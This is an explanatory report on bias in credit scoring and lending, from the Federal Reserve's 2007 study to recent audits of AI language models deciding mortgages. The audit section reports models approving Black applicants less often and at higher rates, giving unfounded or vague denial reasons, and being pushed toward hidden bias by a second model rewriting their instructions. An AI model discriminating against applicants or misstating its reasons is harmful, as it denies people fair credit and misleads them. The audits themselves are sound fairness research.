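In 2003 Congress ordered a study of how scoring affected the groups that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act protects. The Federal Reserve Board, which delivered the study in 2007, obtained the anonymous credit records of 301,536 people from TransUnion, one of the three national credit bureaus. The records dated from June 2003, and TransUnion updated them 18 months later. They contained no information on race or sex, and about a third lacked a date of birth. TransUnion therefore sent names and Social Security numbers to the Social Security Administration, which supplied the Board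 with the details people had given when applying for a Social Security card. Neither TransUnion nor the Administration saw the other's data.

The Administration found almost 80% of the sample in its records, including 90% of the people who had a credit score. Race was harder to establish than age or sex. Before 1981 the application form offered only "White", "Black" and "Other", and about 40% of the matched people had filled in that version. The Board's staff used birthplace, language, neighborhood and other clues to estimate which of them would have chosen Hispanic, Asian or Native American if they could have. The figures for Hispanic and Asian people are therefore probably less certain than those for Black people.

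Federal Reserve Board staff ranked everyone from 1 to 100, with 50 as the middle of the population. They reported that the average rank on TransUnion's commercial score was 54.8 for Asian people, 54.0 for non-Hispanic white people, 38.2 for Hispanic people and 25.6 for Black people. More than half of Black people ranked in the lowest fifth, compared with 16% of white people. People under 30 averaged 34.3, and those aged 62 or older averaged 68.1. Men and women had nearly the same scores.

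Other differences between the groups accounted for part of these gaps. The gap between Black and white people was 28.3 points before any adjustment. It fell to 22.8 when the staff compared people of the same age and marital status, to 18.7 when they added estimates of income based on census data, and to 13.4 when they also adjusted for the average credit score in each person's neighborhood. For Hispanic people, the same steps reduced the gap from 15.7 points to 3.9. The last step may remove too much of the gap, because in a segregated city a neighborhood's average score partly reflects the race of the people who live there. The income estimates were also rough, and the staff had no data on wealth or work history.

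### Defaults at the same score

The staff then tested calibration by checking whether each person had become at least 90 days late on an account, or had a new collection or public record such as a court judgment, in the 18 months after June 2003. By this measure, 28% of people had a bad outcome. The staff also used a narrower measure limited to accounts opened after the scores were calculated, so a score could not already reflect the default it was supposed to predict. Only 3.4% of those accounts went bad.

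According to the Federal Reserve Board, people with higher scores defaulted less often within every group, but default rates at the same score differed between groups. Black people, single people and residents of low-income or mostly minority neighborhoods defaulted more often than other people with the same scores. Asian people, married people and immigrants, especially recent ones, defaulted less often than others with the same scores. The results for young people depended on which score and which measure of default the Board's staff used.

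A lender relying on the score would have expected too few defaults from Black borrowers, and adjusting for race would have lowered their scores. Many critics had feared the opposite error. Differences in loan terms explained almost none of the gap between races when the staff compared new loans with similar terms, even though a high interest rate can itself cause a default.

The study found clearer evidence of unfairness to recent immigrants. Their American credit histories were short, so their files looked like those of young people, who tend to repay less reliably. As a result, recent immigrants had lower scores than their repayment justified. The Board suggested that credit bureaus could collect records of rent and other regular bills, or credit records from immigrants' home countries.

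People with the same score were not always treated the same either. The staff inferred a refusal when a lender requested someone's file and no new account followed. At the same score, Black and Hispanic people had somewhat higher refusal rates by this measure, and Black borrowers paid higher interest rates than white borrowers. The score cannot explain these differences. Lenders may have been responding to something missing from the data, such as the size of a down payment, or they may have been discriminating.

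### Removing the proxies

The staff wanted to find out whether credit scores partly stood in for race or age, but the commercial formulas were secret, so they built a model they could examine. From the 312 credit characteristics that TransUnion supplied to modelers, they chose the 19 that best predicted default. The model had separate scorecards for thin files, files with no serious blemish and files with at least one. It predicted default about as well as the commercial scores.

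The staff dropped each characteristic one at a time and recalculated the scores. This rarely moved any group's average by more than a point, because the remaining characteristics contained much of the same information. The exception was the average age of a person's accounts, on the scorecard for unblemished files. Without it, the average score rose by 5.4 points for people under 30 and 6.7 for recent immigrants. Adding characteristics to the model also made little difference. The staff looked closely at finance-company accounts, which critics had objected to, but these had almost no effect on any group's average.

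In the strongest test, the staff refitted the model using only white people. A characteristic that predicts default only because it helps to distinguish Black borrowers from white ones should lose its predictive power in that sample. When the staff used the refitted model to score the whole population, the scores hardly changed. They got the same result when they kept everyone in the sample and added race to the equation, so that the other characteristics would no longer act as proxies for it.

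Repeating the exercise for age did change the scores. The staff fitted the model once using only people aged 40 or older and once with age added to the equation. Both versions gave more weight to length of credit history than the ordinary model did, so young people's scores fell and older people's rose. The ordinary model had slightly favored the young, even though their average scores were much lower.

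This is good evidence against the claim that credit-history scores work by detecting race. It does not rule out disparate impact, since the 28-point gap remained. A past default predicts future default among white people too, so it is not a proxy for race, but using it lowers Black people's scores more often if they have more past defaults. The sample was too small for the staff to test the model on people whose data they had not used to build it. They also studied only scores based on bureau files, so their result may not hold for a lender's own scorecard that includes a question such as where an applicant lives.

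Robert Avery, Kenneth Brevoort and Glenn Canner, economists at the Federal Reserve, followed up the study in papers from 2009 and 2012. They again found that Black people defaulted more often than white people with the same score. They also found that the racial gap in scores came mainly from records of missed payments, not from the age of accounts. Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Access in the United States*, cite these findings and extend them with far more data, linking credit records to census and tax records for over 25 million people.

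In the newer data, which run to 2020, the average VantageScore was 719 for white people, 621 for Black people, 670 for Hispanic people and 746 for Asian people. VantageScore Solutions, the company behind the score, had reported in 2022 that the score was calibrated by race. But among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, Bakker and colleagues found that 61% of Black people became at least 90 days late on a payment within four years, compared with 47% of white people and 39% of Asian people.

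The two results differ mainly because VantageScore Solutions used the racial makeup of ZIP codes in place of each person's race. Suppose that the true rates at a given score are 61% for Black people and 47% for white people. A ZIP code that is 60% Black and 40% white would have a rate of about 55%, and one that is 10% Black and 90% white would have a rate of about 48%, so the 14-point difference would shrink by half. The Federal Reserve's staff had found a similar effect in the 2007 study. When they replaced each person's race with the racial makeup of their census block, the gap in average scores between Black and white people fell from 28 points to 15.

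Scores also fail the other standard of equal treatment, because Bakker and colleagues still found gaps in scores between groups when they compared people with the same later record of delinquency. Both failures can occur together when a score reflects only some of the difference in risk between groups. Reflecting some of the difference lowers the scores of people in the riskier group who will repay, but because the score misses the rest, that group still defaults more often than its scores predict.

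By age 30, 73% of Black people and 36% of white people in the records had been at least 90 days late on something in the previous four years. Income and wealth together explained no more than about a third of this difference. The most common cause of delinquency was a non-medical debt in collection, usually an unpaid phone, television or utility bill, and such debts averaged about $984 per person. These unpaid bills help predict other delinquencies, but they are much less serious than a mortgage default, and they can lower a person's score for years.

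### Why scores are less accurate for some groups

A score can be accurate for a group on average but still distinguish poorly between its members. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, studied this among mortgage applicants, using TransUnion records for 50 million people from 2009 to 2017. They estimated race and ethnicity from names and addresses, and defined low income as the bottom quarter of their sample.

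Their main measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen person who repaid had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who defaulted. A score that ranks people at random has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. The AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for low-income applicants than for higher-income ones.

One possible cause of the gap in accuracy is that a single formula, fitted mostly to white and better-off borrowers, misses patterns specific to other groups. To test this, Blattner and Nelson built their own models, some using machine learning. They fitted separate models to each group, and in another test gave the groups equal weight. Neither change narrowed the gap much. These results support Fair Isaac's long-standing claim that much the same things predict repayment in every group.

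The credit files mattered more. The AUC was 0.72 for applicants with only one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two accounts. Scores were also less accurate for people with a serious past default (0.72) than for people without one (0.82), and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have such a default.

To estimate how much of the gap in accuracy these differences explained, Blattner and Nelson sorted applicants into nine types by the thickness of their files, whether they had a mortgage and whether they had defaulted before. The mix of types accounted for 0.025 of the 0.054 difference in AUC between minority and other applicants, or 46%. Across their comparisons by race and income, the share ranged from 46% to 53%. Thin files account for only part of that share, because the types also reflect mortgages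 and past defaults.

Most of the unexplained half concerned people with no recorded default. Among them, a first default was harder to predict for people from disadvantaged groups. Adding records of payday loans, which ordinary bureau files leave out, did not help. The cause may be these applicants' less stable incomes. If so, a fuller file would not solve the problem, because a future layoff can't be predicted from past payments.

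Noise can also make a score look biased. Suppose two people each score 650 and one belongs to a group with a higher average risk. A noisy score is sometimes too high or too low by chance, and the person from the riskier group is more likely to have a score that is too high. That group will then default more often at 650 even if the formula has no systematic error against either group. Blattner and Nelson showed in simulations that such noise could produce the pattern they saw in their own data, which resembled the Federal Reserve's.

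They also modeled a mortgage lender's decisions and estimated that making scores equally precise for everyone would reduce the gap in approval rates by up to half. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants went to people whom the lender had been wrong to refuse, given their expected risk. The model left out interest rates and assumed that lenders knew how noisy each group's scores were, so the estimate is rough. It still suggests that better information could help more than a better formula. That information will be hard to get, though, because people build up a credit record mainly by borrowing, and being refused a loan makes it harder for someone with little credit history to add to it.

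### People without scores, and files with errors

Tests of accuracy leave out people who have no score. In 2015 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau estimated that 26 million American adults had no credit record in 2010, and the estimate became a standard reference. Kambara (2025), in *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate*, cut it to 13.5 million. The original sample had omitted people whose files contained only deferred student loans, collections or closed accounts. Kambara also stopped counting files that contained only lenders' inquiries as credit records. This change raised the estimate, but correcting the omission lowered it by more.

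| Share of US adults | 2010, as first published | 2010, corrected | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit record | 11.0% | 5.8% | 2.7% |
| A record but no score | 8.3% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| A score | 80.7% | 81.6% | 87.5% |

The correction changed the number of people without a usable record much less. Most of the people removed from the first row moved to the second, because a file with only collections or closed accounts rarely produces a score. Without a score, they could still have trouble with a lender that relied on one. The first two rows together make up 19.3% of adults in the original estimate and 18.5% in the corrected one. By 2020 the total had fallen to 12.5%, or about 32 million people.

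The 2020 estimate that 2.7% of adults had no credit record is probably too low. Kambara subtracted the number of credit files from the number of adults, but some files belong to people the census does not count, such as those who have moved abroad. Bakker and colleagues instead looked for each person's file and found one for 91% of people by age 30. The figure was 94% for Black people, so having no file does not explain the racial gap in scores at that age.

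Errors in credit files are another source of inaccurate scores. Peter McCorkell, Fair Isaac's general counsel, acknowledged in the exchange with Bradford that wrong data produce wrong scores, but pointed out that wrong data mislead loan officers too. Scoring had still made errors harder to work around. A mortgage underwriter could once disregard a disputed item, but a score would not change until the bureau corrected its file. Lenders could ignore a score they knew to be wrong, though McCorkell conceded that many did not make the effort to document such cases. Blattner and Nelson cite a 2013 Federal Trade Commission study of credit report errors as evidence on how common measurement error is, but counting errors does not by itself show whether they affect some groups more than others.

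### The people lenders refused

The most important evidence missing from these studies is how refused applicants would have repaid their loans. The Federal Reserve Board could observe performance and interest rates only for people who had received credit, and its staff expected that refused applicants would have done worse. Some people also never apply because they expect a refusal, and they do not appear in the records as refusals. The default rates come from 18 months of fairly good economic conditions, so they may be lower than they would be in a recession.

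This gap makes wrongful refusals harder to measure than calibration. Researchers can test calibration among borrowers, at least over the range of scores that lenders accept. But to count wrongful refusals, they need to know how many refused applicants would have repaid, a number Bradford could assume. Scores that are calibrated among borrowers may also not be calibrated for all applicants, because lenders chose whom to accept. Fair Isaac's test of race for Household Finance had the same weakness.

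Blattner and Nelson approximated the missing evidence in two ways. They looked at whether people who failed to get a mortgage defaulted on other debts, such as credit cards and car loans, over the next two years. They also used bank examinations under the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977, which encourages banks to lend in all parts of their local area. Banks lend more freely just before an examination, so some applicants get mortgages they would not have received at another time. Whether these borrowers repay is evidence about people close to the cut-off, but not about those far below it.

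Using other debts to judge mortgage risk assumes that people treat a mortgage much as they treat a credit card. Among approved applicants, default on other debts was closely related to default on the mortgage. But Bradford had argued that lower-income buyers, who are disproportionately from minority groups, would sacrifice more to keep a home than to stay current on other debts. If this was true of the applicants lenders refused, their missed card and car payments would make them look like worse mortgage risks than they were.

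## Experiments that change the model or the applicant

Records of past lending can show that two groups fared differently, but the groups usually differ in income, savings and debts as well as in race or sex. Experimenters address this by changing one thing at a time. Some remove a forbidden variable from a scoring model or switch to a more flexible method, then check whose scores change. Others keep the model the same and submit the same application twice, changing only the applicant's race or something that hints at it.

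### Leaving out a forbidden variable

In 1975 lenders told Congress that banning variables would damage their decisions, a claim that could be tested on old accounts. Nevin and Churchill reported in 1979 that dropping age and marital status did little harm to a scoring system, but that also dropping secondary variables would do much more. Lenders had therefore overstated the harm a narrow ban would do. They had better grounds to fear the effects test, which could apply to questions that mentioned neither age nor marriage.

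A lender can drop a useful variable with little loss of predictive accuracy if the remaining ones contain some of the same information. Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans, half from group A and half from group B, and 12% of group A would default, compared with 4% of group B. Renting a home makes no difference to the risk within either group, but 80% of group A and 30% of group B rent.

| | Group A | Group B | Would default |
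|---|---|---|---|
| Renters | 400 | 150 | 54 of 550 (9.8%) |
| Owners | 100 | 350 | 26 of 450 (5.8%) |

A model that includes both variables gives renting no weight. If the law removes the group variable, the refitted model penalizes renters by 4 percentage points, because renting now signals membership of group A. In general, suppose the true relationship is

default rate = *a* + *bG* + *cR*

where *G* is 1 for group A and 0 for group B, and *R* is 1 for renters and 0 for owners. Without *G*, the weight on renting changes from *c* to *c* + *bd*, where *d* is group A's share of the renters minus its share of the owners. Here *c* is 0, *b* is 8 points and *d* is 73% minus 22%, or about 0.51, which gives the 4 points.

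The refitted model estimates an average risk of 9% for group A and 7% for group B, so it restores a quarter of the true 8-point gap. Its estimates are furthest off for renters in group B, at more than double their true risk, and owners in group A, at less than half. Each extra proxy can restore more of the gap, and if there were enough to identify everyone's group, the ban would change nothing. In its 2007 refits, the Federal Reserve looked for this kind of shift in the weights and found almost none for race.

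Ignoring a trait protects people only if the trait would have counted against them. Chandler and Ewert, two professors at Georgia State University, argued in 1976 that sex would have counted in women's favor. Chandler was also president of Management Decision Systems, the firm behind the 1987 bureau score. *Equal Credit Opportunity Act: How Much Can Women Expect?* (Cuomo, 1981) reproduces figures from their study of a major bank's accounts.

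| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Had a low income | 58.8% | 23.6% |
| Bad accounts among those with a low income | 40% | 51% |
| Owned a home | 15.7% | 24.3% |
| Bad accounts among homeowners | 11% | 26% |

The sample was constructed so that half its accounts were bad, so these percentages are far above real default rates. At a bank where 5% of accounts go bad, they would correspond to about 3.4% for low-income women and 5.2% for low-income men. A scorecard that ignores sex has to give both groups the same points for low income, which overstates the women's risk and understates the men's. The points are more accurate for men because most applicants were men. The same answer could also mean different things for men and women. Chandler and Ewert suggested that having only one or two bank references might be a warning sign in a man, who typically handled the family's finances, but a good sign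 in a woman. They concluded that a separate system for women would give women more credit.

This supports William Fair's warning that bans on information could hurt the people they were meant to help. But the study used accounts that the bank had already approved, which is a common weakness in such research. Cuomo cites testimony that lenders required women to have higher salaries, fewer debts and steadier jobs than men. If this bank did the same, the women in its files were unusually safe borrowers, and their advantage would have shrunk as the bank accepted more women. Cuomo favored a legal way around the ban, the special-purpose credit programs under Regulation B, which let lenders ask about sex to serve a disadvantaged group.

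### More flexible models

On a traditional scorecard, a low income lowers every applicant's score by the same number of points, whatever their other answers. Machine-learning models can fit curved relationships and combinations of factors that a scorecard misses. More accurate prediction could help fulfil Freddie Mac's 1990s promise of wider access. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) tested who would benefit. They predicted default on American mortgages with logistic regression, a traditional model, and with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

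Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the random forest. It may have been better at inferring race from the permitted variables, which the researchers call triangulation, or its flexibility may have let it detect real differences in risk that happened to be unevenly distributed between groups.

A more flexible model can lower the estimated risk for a smaller share of Black applicants than of others, even if the added information predicts default equally well in both groups. In an invented example, a scorecard puts 100 applicants in one income band and gives them all a 10% risk of default. A more flexible model combines income with job history and splits them into 50 people with a 6% risk and 50 with a 14% risk. Of the 100 applicants, 20 are Black, and 14 of those are in the riskier half. The new model therefore lowers the estimated risk for 30% of the Black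 applicants and 55% of the others.

Fuster and colleagues separated the two explanations by also giving the models race as an explicit input. A random forest that already has race gains nothing by inferring it from other inputs, so any remaining advantage over a logistic regression with the same information must come from flexibility. Flexibility accounted for most of the change. In a simple model of the credit market, the new method also widened differences in interest rates between and within groups.

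This result is evidence against the hope that better prediction would benefit all groups equally, but also against the fear that machine learning mainly works by detecting race. It fits Blattner and Nelson's finding that the contents of credit files matter more than the formula, since a random forest using the same files has no new information about people whose files contain little. The market results are less certain because they depend on assumptions about how lenders would set prices. The mortgage records also cannot show how refused applicants would have repaid.

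Another comparison, *Credit Scores* (2024), used a new model and Experian data to rank people by predicted default. The model improved on the ordinary credit score most for people with the lowest scores. Lenders make most of their refusals in this group, so the potential benefit is large, but a more accurate ranking moves some low scorers down as well as others up.

### Searching for a fairer model

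Applicants in the 1970s had little hope of using the effects test to show that a less discriminatory scorecard existed, because only the lender had the data. A lender can now fit hundreds of models to its own data and compare them. Two models can be equally accurate overall but misjudge different people, so the lender can choose between them.

Suppose 800 white and 200 Black people apply to a lender that is considering two models. Each model would approve 660 people, and their decisions would differ for only 80 applicants.

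| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants approved | 560 (70%) | 545 (68.1%) |
| Black applicants approved | 100 (50%) | 115 (57.5%) |
| Approved by this model only | 35 white, 5 Black | 20 white, 20 Black |
| Defaults among those 40 people | 4 | 4 |
| Black approval rate divided by white rate | 0.71 | 0.84 |

Both models produce the same number of loans and defaults, but only Model 2 passes the "80% rule", a rough test from employment law that compares the rates at which two groups succeed. Fair's objection to restricting information does not apply here, because the lender chooses between models without giving up any information. Choosing Model 2 does mean that 15 fewer white applicants get loans.

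A search like this can mislead if the lender tests its models on too few people. Among hundreds of candidate models, some will show a smaller gap by luck and lose that advantage with new applicants. The lender also needs to know applicants' race to measure the gap, which is a problem outside mortgage lending. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (Kumar, Hines and Dickerson, 2022) explains that Regulation B let lenders ask about race to test their own compliance, but few did, possibly because they feared that the results would support claims against them. The CFPB has sometimes estimated race from surnames and addresses instead. Estimates based partly on neighborhood can understate gaps, as Bakker and colleagues found with VantageScore, so a lender that relies on them may choose a model that is less fair than it looks.

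Even a good search may find little room for improvement in ordinary credit files. Blattner and Nelson hardly narrowed the gap in accuracy by refitting their models. However, they were not trying to equalize approval rates, so their result does not rule out alternatives like Model 2. Lenders also have less legal reason to look for such alternatives now that the CFPB has removed the effects test.

### The same application with a different race

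Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn by predicting text, not by being fitted to a lender's records of who repaid. A model that recommends a loan decision is in this respect more like a loan officer whose training is unknown than like a scorecard. Audits of these models therefore test the old hope that automation would remove human prejudice, but not the scorecards that inspired that hope.

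For *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (2025), Bowen, Stein and colleagues began an experiment in April 2024 using 1,000 real mortgage applications from 2022. They made six versions of each, labeling the applicant Black or white and assigning a credit score of 640, 715 or 790. They then asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate. The model approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than otherwise identical white applicants and recommended interest rates 0.35 points higher. The approval gap grew to 13.3 points for applicants with low credit scores. Seven other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta showed similar patterns.

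This resembles Household Finance's points for race, except that nobody had chosen the penalty. The researchers also tested age and sex, which had troubled Congress in the 1970s. In slides from January 2026, Bowen and colleagues report that GPT-4 Turbo approved 70-year-olds 1.6 percentage points less often than 30-year-olds, at interest rates 0.17 percentage points higher. They found no significant difference between men and women.

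Automated lending systems do not normally receive an applicant's race, so the more realistic tests use hints. The results vary widely.

| Audit | What changed | Model | Approval gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowen and colleagues | Stated race | GPT-4 Turbo | 8.5 |
| Bowen and colleagues | Name | GPT-4 Turbo | 1.3 |
| Bowen and colleagues | City | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.3 (not significant) |
| Tripathy and Buckmann | Name | Gemma 3 | None |
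| Agarwal and colleagues | Neighborhood | Llama 3.1 | 12.0 |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Neighborhood | Mistral 7B | 0.6 |

For *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) wrote 1,500 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or white Americans. Google's Gemma 3 treated the two versions alike, and the researchers repeated their main findings with the open models Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5.

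In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) took 8,373 real applications from neighborhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations and made a second version of each, changing the neighborhood to a mostly white one in the same city region with a similar average income. Three of the four models denied the original version more often. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.1 denied 54.7% of applications from Hispanic neighborhoods in New York and 34.0% of the same applications when the neighborhood was changed to a white one.

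The same Llama model thus appears fair in one audit and badly biased in the other. One likely reason is that Agarwal and colleagues' applications gave the minority percentage of the neighborhood's population, which comes much closer to stating race than a name does. The applications also omitted credit scores, which the public mortgage data do not include. Without them, the models may have given more weight to the neighborhood, as the researchers acknowledge. Finally, real lenders had already refused every one of these applications, so many were probably weak, and Bowen and colleagues found the largest gaps among weak applications.

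Instructions to be fair have mixed effects. Adding "use no bias" to the request eliminated GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap and reduced its interest-rate gap from 0.35 to 0.14 points. In Agarwal and colleagues' audit, telling Llama 3.1 to ignore the neighborhood cut its average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. Reminding Qwen2.5 of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act raised its gap from 4.1 to 6.8. The audit did not use the message format that most of these models were trained on, which may have changed how the models responded to instructions.

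Cook and Kazinnik (2025) suspected in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* that such instructions could hide bias without removing it. They instead adjusted the model's internal calculations to counteract the influence of race. This reduced the gap between Black and white applicants by a third on average, and by up to 70%, without making the model worse overall.

Tripathy and Buckmann's results give some support to that suspicion. Gemma 3 made the same decisions for Black and white names, but its internal calculations differed. The researchers could reverse nearly all the decisions by amplifying the average difference and adding it back at a sensitive stage. They amplified it 5 to 40 times, so this does not show that an ordinary name could have the same effect. They also found that a second language model could rewrite the instructions, without openly asking for bias, until Gemma disadvantaged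 Black applicants. A lender that tested only its original instructions could miss bias introduced by later edits.

### From the laboratory to the lender

Bowen and colleagues compared GPT-4 Turbo with real lenders using 1,000 mortgages for which they had actual credit scores and later payment records. When it was not given borrowers' race, the model recommended higher rates for those who were more likely to fall behind. After adjusting for credit score, debt and loan size relative to the property's value, neither the lenders nor the model charged Black borrowers significantly more. When the researchers disclosed race, the model recommended rates 0.43 points higher for Black borrowers than for comparable white borrowers.

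The researchers argue that this penalty made no business sense because Black and white borrowers had similar delinquency rates, but their evidence for similar rates is weak. The estimated difference has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way, when only about 10% of all the borrowers fell behind. The experiment shows convincingly that the model responded to race, but the sample is too small to show whether race predicted risk, which would not legally justify the penalty anyway.

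Few lenders are likely to let a general-purpose chatbot approve mortgages. Cook and Kazinnik describe their test as a worst case, and Tripathy and Buckmann note that language models usually predict default from tables of figures less well than specialized models. Language models are more useful for extracting information from documents, or for answering customers, whose names and addresses they would normally be given. The 2026 audits also used small open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the exact gaps they found may not apply to the larger commercial systems a lender might buy.

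Lenders could also use a language model to explain refusals, a practice the Office of Consumer Affairs had expected to improve lenders' decisions. Agarwal and colleagues tested this by asking each model to choose its reasons for denial from the nine standard codes that mortgage lenders report. They compared only cases in which the model had denied both versions of an application. A version of Llama adapted for finance cited credit history more often for minority neighborhoods in several states, although the applications contained no credit history. Mistral 7B, which had almost no gap in its decisions, gave "Other" as a reason for 51.3% of denials in New York's Hispanic neighborhoods, compared with 7.7% for the same applicants in white neighborhoods. Applicants can't tell from "Other" what to correct, whereas those denied for too much debt can pay some of it off or show that the figure is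 wrong.

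## Loan records before and after automation

Experiments show how a model treats an applicant, but to learn how the people it replaced would have treated the same applicant, researchers need records of real lending from before and after automation. The best records are for mortgages. Lenders have reported applicants' race to the federal government since 1990 under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. Automated underwriting arrived about five years later, so the earliest reports describe decisions people made without it.

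### Refusals in Boston in 1990

The first reports showed that lenders refused Black and Hispanic applicants two to three times as often as white applicants. Lenders answered that credit histories, debts and down payments, which the reports left out, would explain the difference. To collect the missing facts, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston asked 131 lenders for 38 more pieces of information about each of 1,143 Black and Hispanic applicants and 3,300 white ones (Munnell, Browne and colleagues, 1992, *Mortgage Lending in Boston*). After dropping refinancings, withdrawn applications and incomplete files, they had 3,062 applications, 722 of them from Black and Hispanic people.

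Lenders in this sample refused 28.1% of the minority applicants and 10.3% of the white ones. The lenders' objection was partly right, because minority applicants had less wealth, made smaller down payments and had worse credit records. To see whether race also mattered, the researchers fitted the kind of equation used to build scorecards, with refusal as the outcome and race among the characteristics. The equation predicts the logarithm of the odds, and the weight on race was 0.68, so being Black or Hispanic multiplied an applicant's odds of refusal by e^0.68, or about 2.

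Doubling the odds of refusal raises the chance of refusal much more for a doubtful application than for a strong one. A white applicant with a 2% chance of refusal would have had a 4% chance if Black or Hispanic, and one with a 30% chance would have had a 46% chance. The files showed a similar pattern. Minority applicants with unblemished records had a 97% chance of approval, but fewer than one borrower in five had such a record. More than half of the applications exceeded one of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's benchmarks of 28% of income for housing costs and 36% for all debts. Lenders could excuse this by citing "compensating factors" such as savings or good career prospects, and Munnell and colleagues concluded that lenders did so more readily for white applicants.

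This discretion also made bias hard for bank examiners to catch, because most refused applicants had some flaw that could justify the refusal, and refused minority applicants had weaker finances on average than refused white applicants. The researchers could see the double standard only after combining files from many lenders.

There are two common ways of stating the result. The 1992 paper estimated that lenders would refuse 17% of minority applicants with the same characteristics as white applicants, compared with 11% of the white applicants. The final 1996 version, which the Boston Fed (2020) summarized, started from the minority applicants' characteristics instead. Lenders refused 28% of these applicants and would have refused 20% of white applicants like them. The second gap is wider, at 8 points rather than 6, probably because more of the minority applicants' applications were doubtful.

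### The dispute over the Boston study

The study led regulators to change how they examined banks, and it soon attracted critics. In *Mortgage Lending in Boston?*, Browne answered claims that the study had left out variables, used the wrong equation, relied on faulty data and ignored foreclosures.

Some critics got very different results from the same files. American Banker's *Boston Fed's Bias Study Was Deeply Flawed* reported that a few added variables cut the excess refusal rate for minority applicants from 60% to 23%. Correcting errors, such as a loan recorded at 946% of the home's value, cut it to 14%. Day and Liebowitz (1998), in *Mortgage Lending to Minorities*, found that the evidence of discrimination disappeared once they removed the worst irregularities. Harrison (1998), in *Mortgage Lending in Boston*, blamed invalid statistical methods and found no significant evidence of discrimination.

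Two re-analyses for government agencies produced results closer to the original study's. In *An Evaluation of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston's Study* (1994), Glennon and Stengel, economists at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, tried other equations and corrected the obvious errors. They attributed about half of the gap in refusals to applicants' finances and neighborhoods, and the other half to different treatment by race. They called this a "qualified confirmation" because they could not check everything with the data the Boston Fed had released.

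Turner, Yinger and colleagues (1999), working for the federal housing department, concluded in *What We Know About Mortgage Lending Discrimination in America* that neither data errors nor missing variables could explain the gap. One disputed variable recorded whether an applicant had met the lender's guidelines. Lenders filled in the survey after making their decisions, so a lender that had refused someone had a motive to answer "no". Turner and colleagues tested whether this variable stood in for missing facts about credit histories and found that it did not. If it instead reflected legitimate differences between lenders' rules, it could account for about 27% of the gap.

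Turner and colleagues disagreed with Munnell and colleagues about what the rest of the gap proved. If all Boston lenders followed the same guidelines, the remaining gap was disparate treatment. If guidelines varied, some of it could come from rules that a lender applied to everyone. In either case, Turner and colleagues thought the Munnell study had created a presumption of discrimination that lenders would have to rebut.

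The economist Gary Becker raised a different objection. If lenders held minority applicants to a higher standard, the minority borrowers they approved should have defaulted less, and default rates did not seem to show this. Tootell, one of the Boston researchers, replied to Becker. But an average default rate can hide a double standard, as an invented example shows.

| Risk of default | White applicants | Black applicants |
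|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 20 |
| 4% | 10 | 50 |
| 8% | 10 | 30 |

Suppose a lender accepts all 100 white applicants but refuses the 30 Black applicants with an 8% risk of default. Its white borrowers default 2.0% of the time and its Black borrowers 3.1%, even though it held Black applicants to a stricter standard. To detect the double standard, a researcher would have to compare the riskiest borrowers the lender accepted from each group, and loan records rarely identify them.

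The gap in Boston was therefore probably real, and too large for applicants' finances to explain. How much of it came from prejudice is less certain. Automated underwriting has to improve on a human baseline somewhere between the critics' near-zero estimates and 8 points.

### The same loans, judged twice

Underwriters could be biased and still be good at spotting bad risks. To compare them with software, researchers at Freddie Mac took almost 1,000 mortgages that Freddie Mac had bought for an affordable-housing program. A major lender had made the loans in 1993 and 1994, and underwriters had rated each one by hand as "accept" or "caution". The researchers ran the loans through Loan Prospector, Freddie Mac's automated system, and checked which borrowers had fallen at least 90 days behind by mid-2001. Gates, Perry and Zorn published the test in 2002, and *Automated Underwriting* (Gates, Waldron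 and Zorn, 2003) reproduced its results.

| Underwriters' rating | Software's rating (1995 version) | Share of loans | Delinquency rate (average = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Accept | 24.0% | 0.21 |
| Caution | Accept | 20.8% | 0.21 |
| Accept | Caution | 27.5% | 1.75 |
| Caution | Caution | 27.7% | 1.52 |

Among loans that the software accepted, the underwriters' opinion made no difference to the outcome. Overall, loans that underwriters accepted went bad at 1.03 times the average rate and those they marked "caution" at 0.96 times, so their ratings were no better than chance. Loans that the software marked "caution" went bad almost eight times as often as those it accepted.

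The first version of the software was also stricter than the underwriters, accepting 45% of these loans compared with their 52%. That is some evidence that automation was at first tougher on lower-income borrowers. The 2000 version accepted 87%, and those loans went bad at 0.70 times the average rate, a lower rate than for the loans the underwriters had accepted.

Better prediction explains only part of this increase. Loans the 2000 version accepted went bad more than three times as often as those the 1995 version accepted, so Freddie Mac had also become willing to take more risk. If the 2000 version still accepted every loan the 1995 version would have, the loans it added went bad about 1.2 times as often as the average.

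Freddie Mac sold the software, employed the 2003 authors and owned the data. It also had a legal interest in the results. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Study Finds Freddie Mac's Automated Underwriting Less Biased Against Minority, Low-Income Applicants* reported that the test could affect new class actions against Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae. The test covers only loans the lender made, not applicants it turned away. The developers of the 2000 version also had several more years of repayment records than the underwriters had when they rated the loans. Even so, the test would have to be badly wrong for the underwriters' ratings to have been good.

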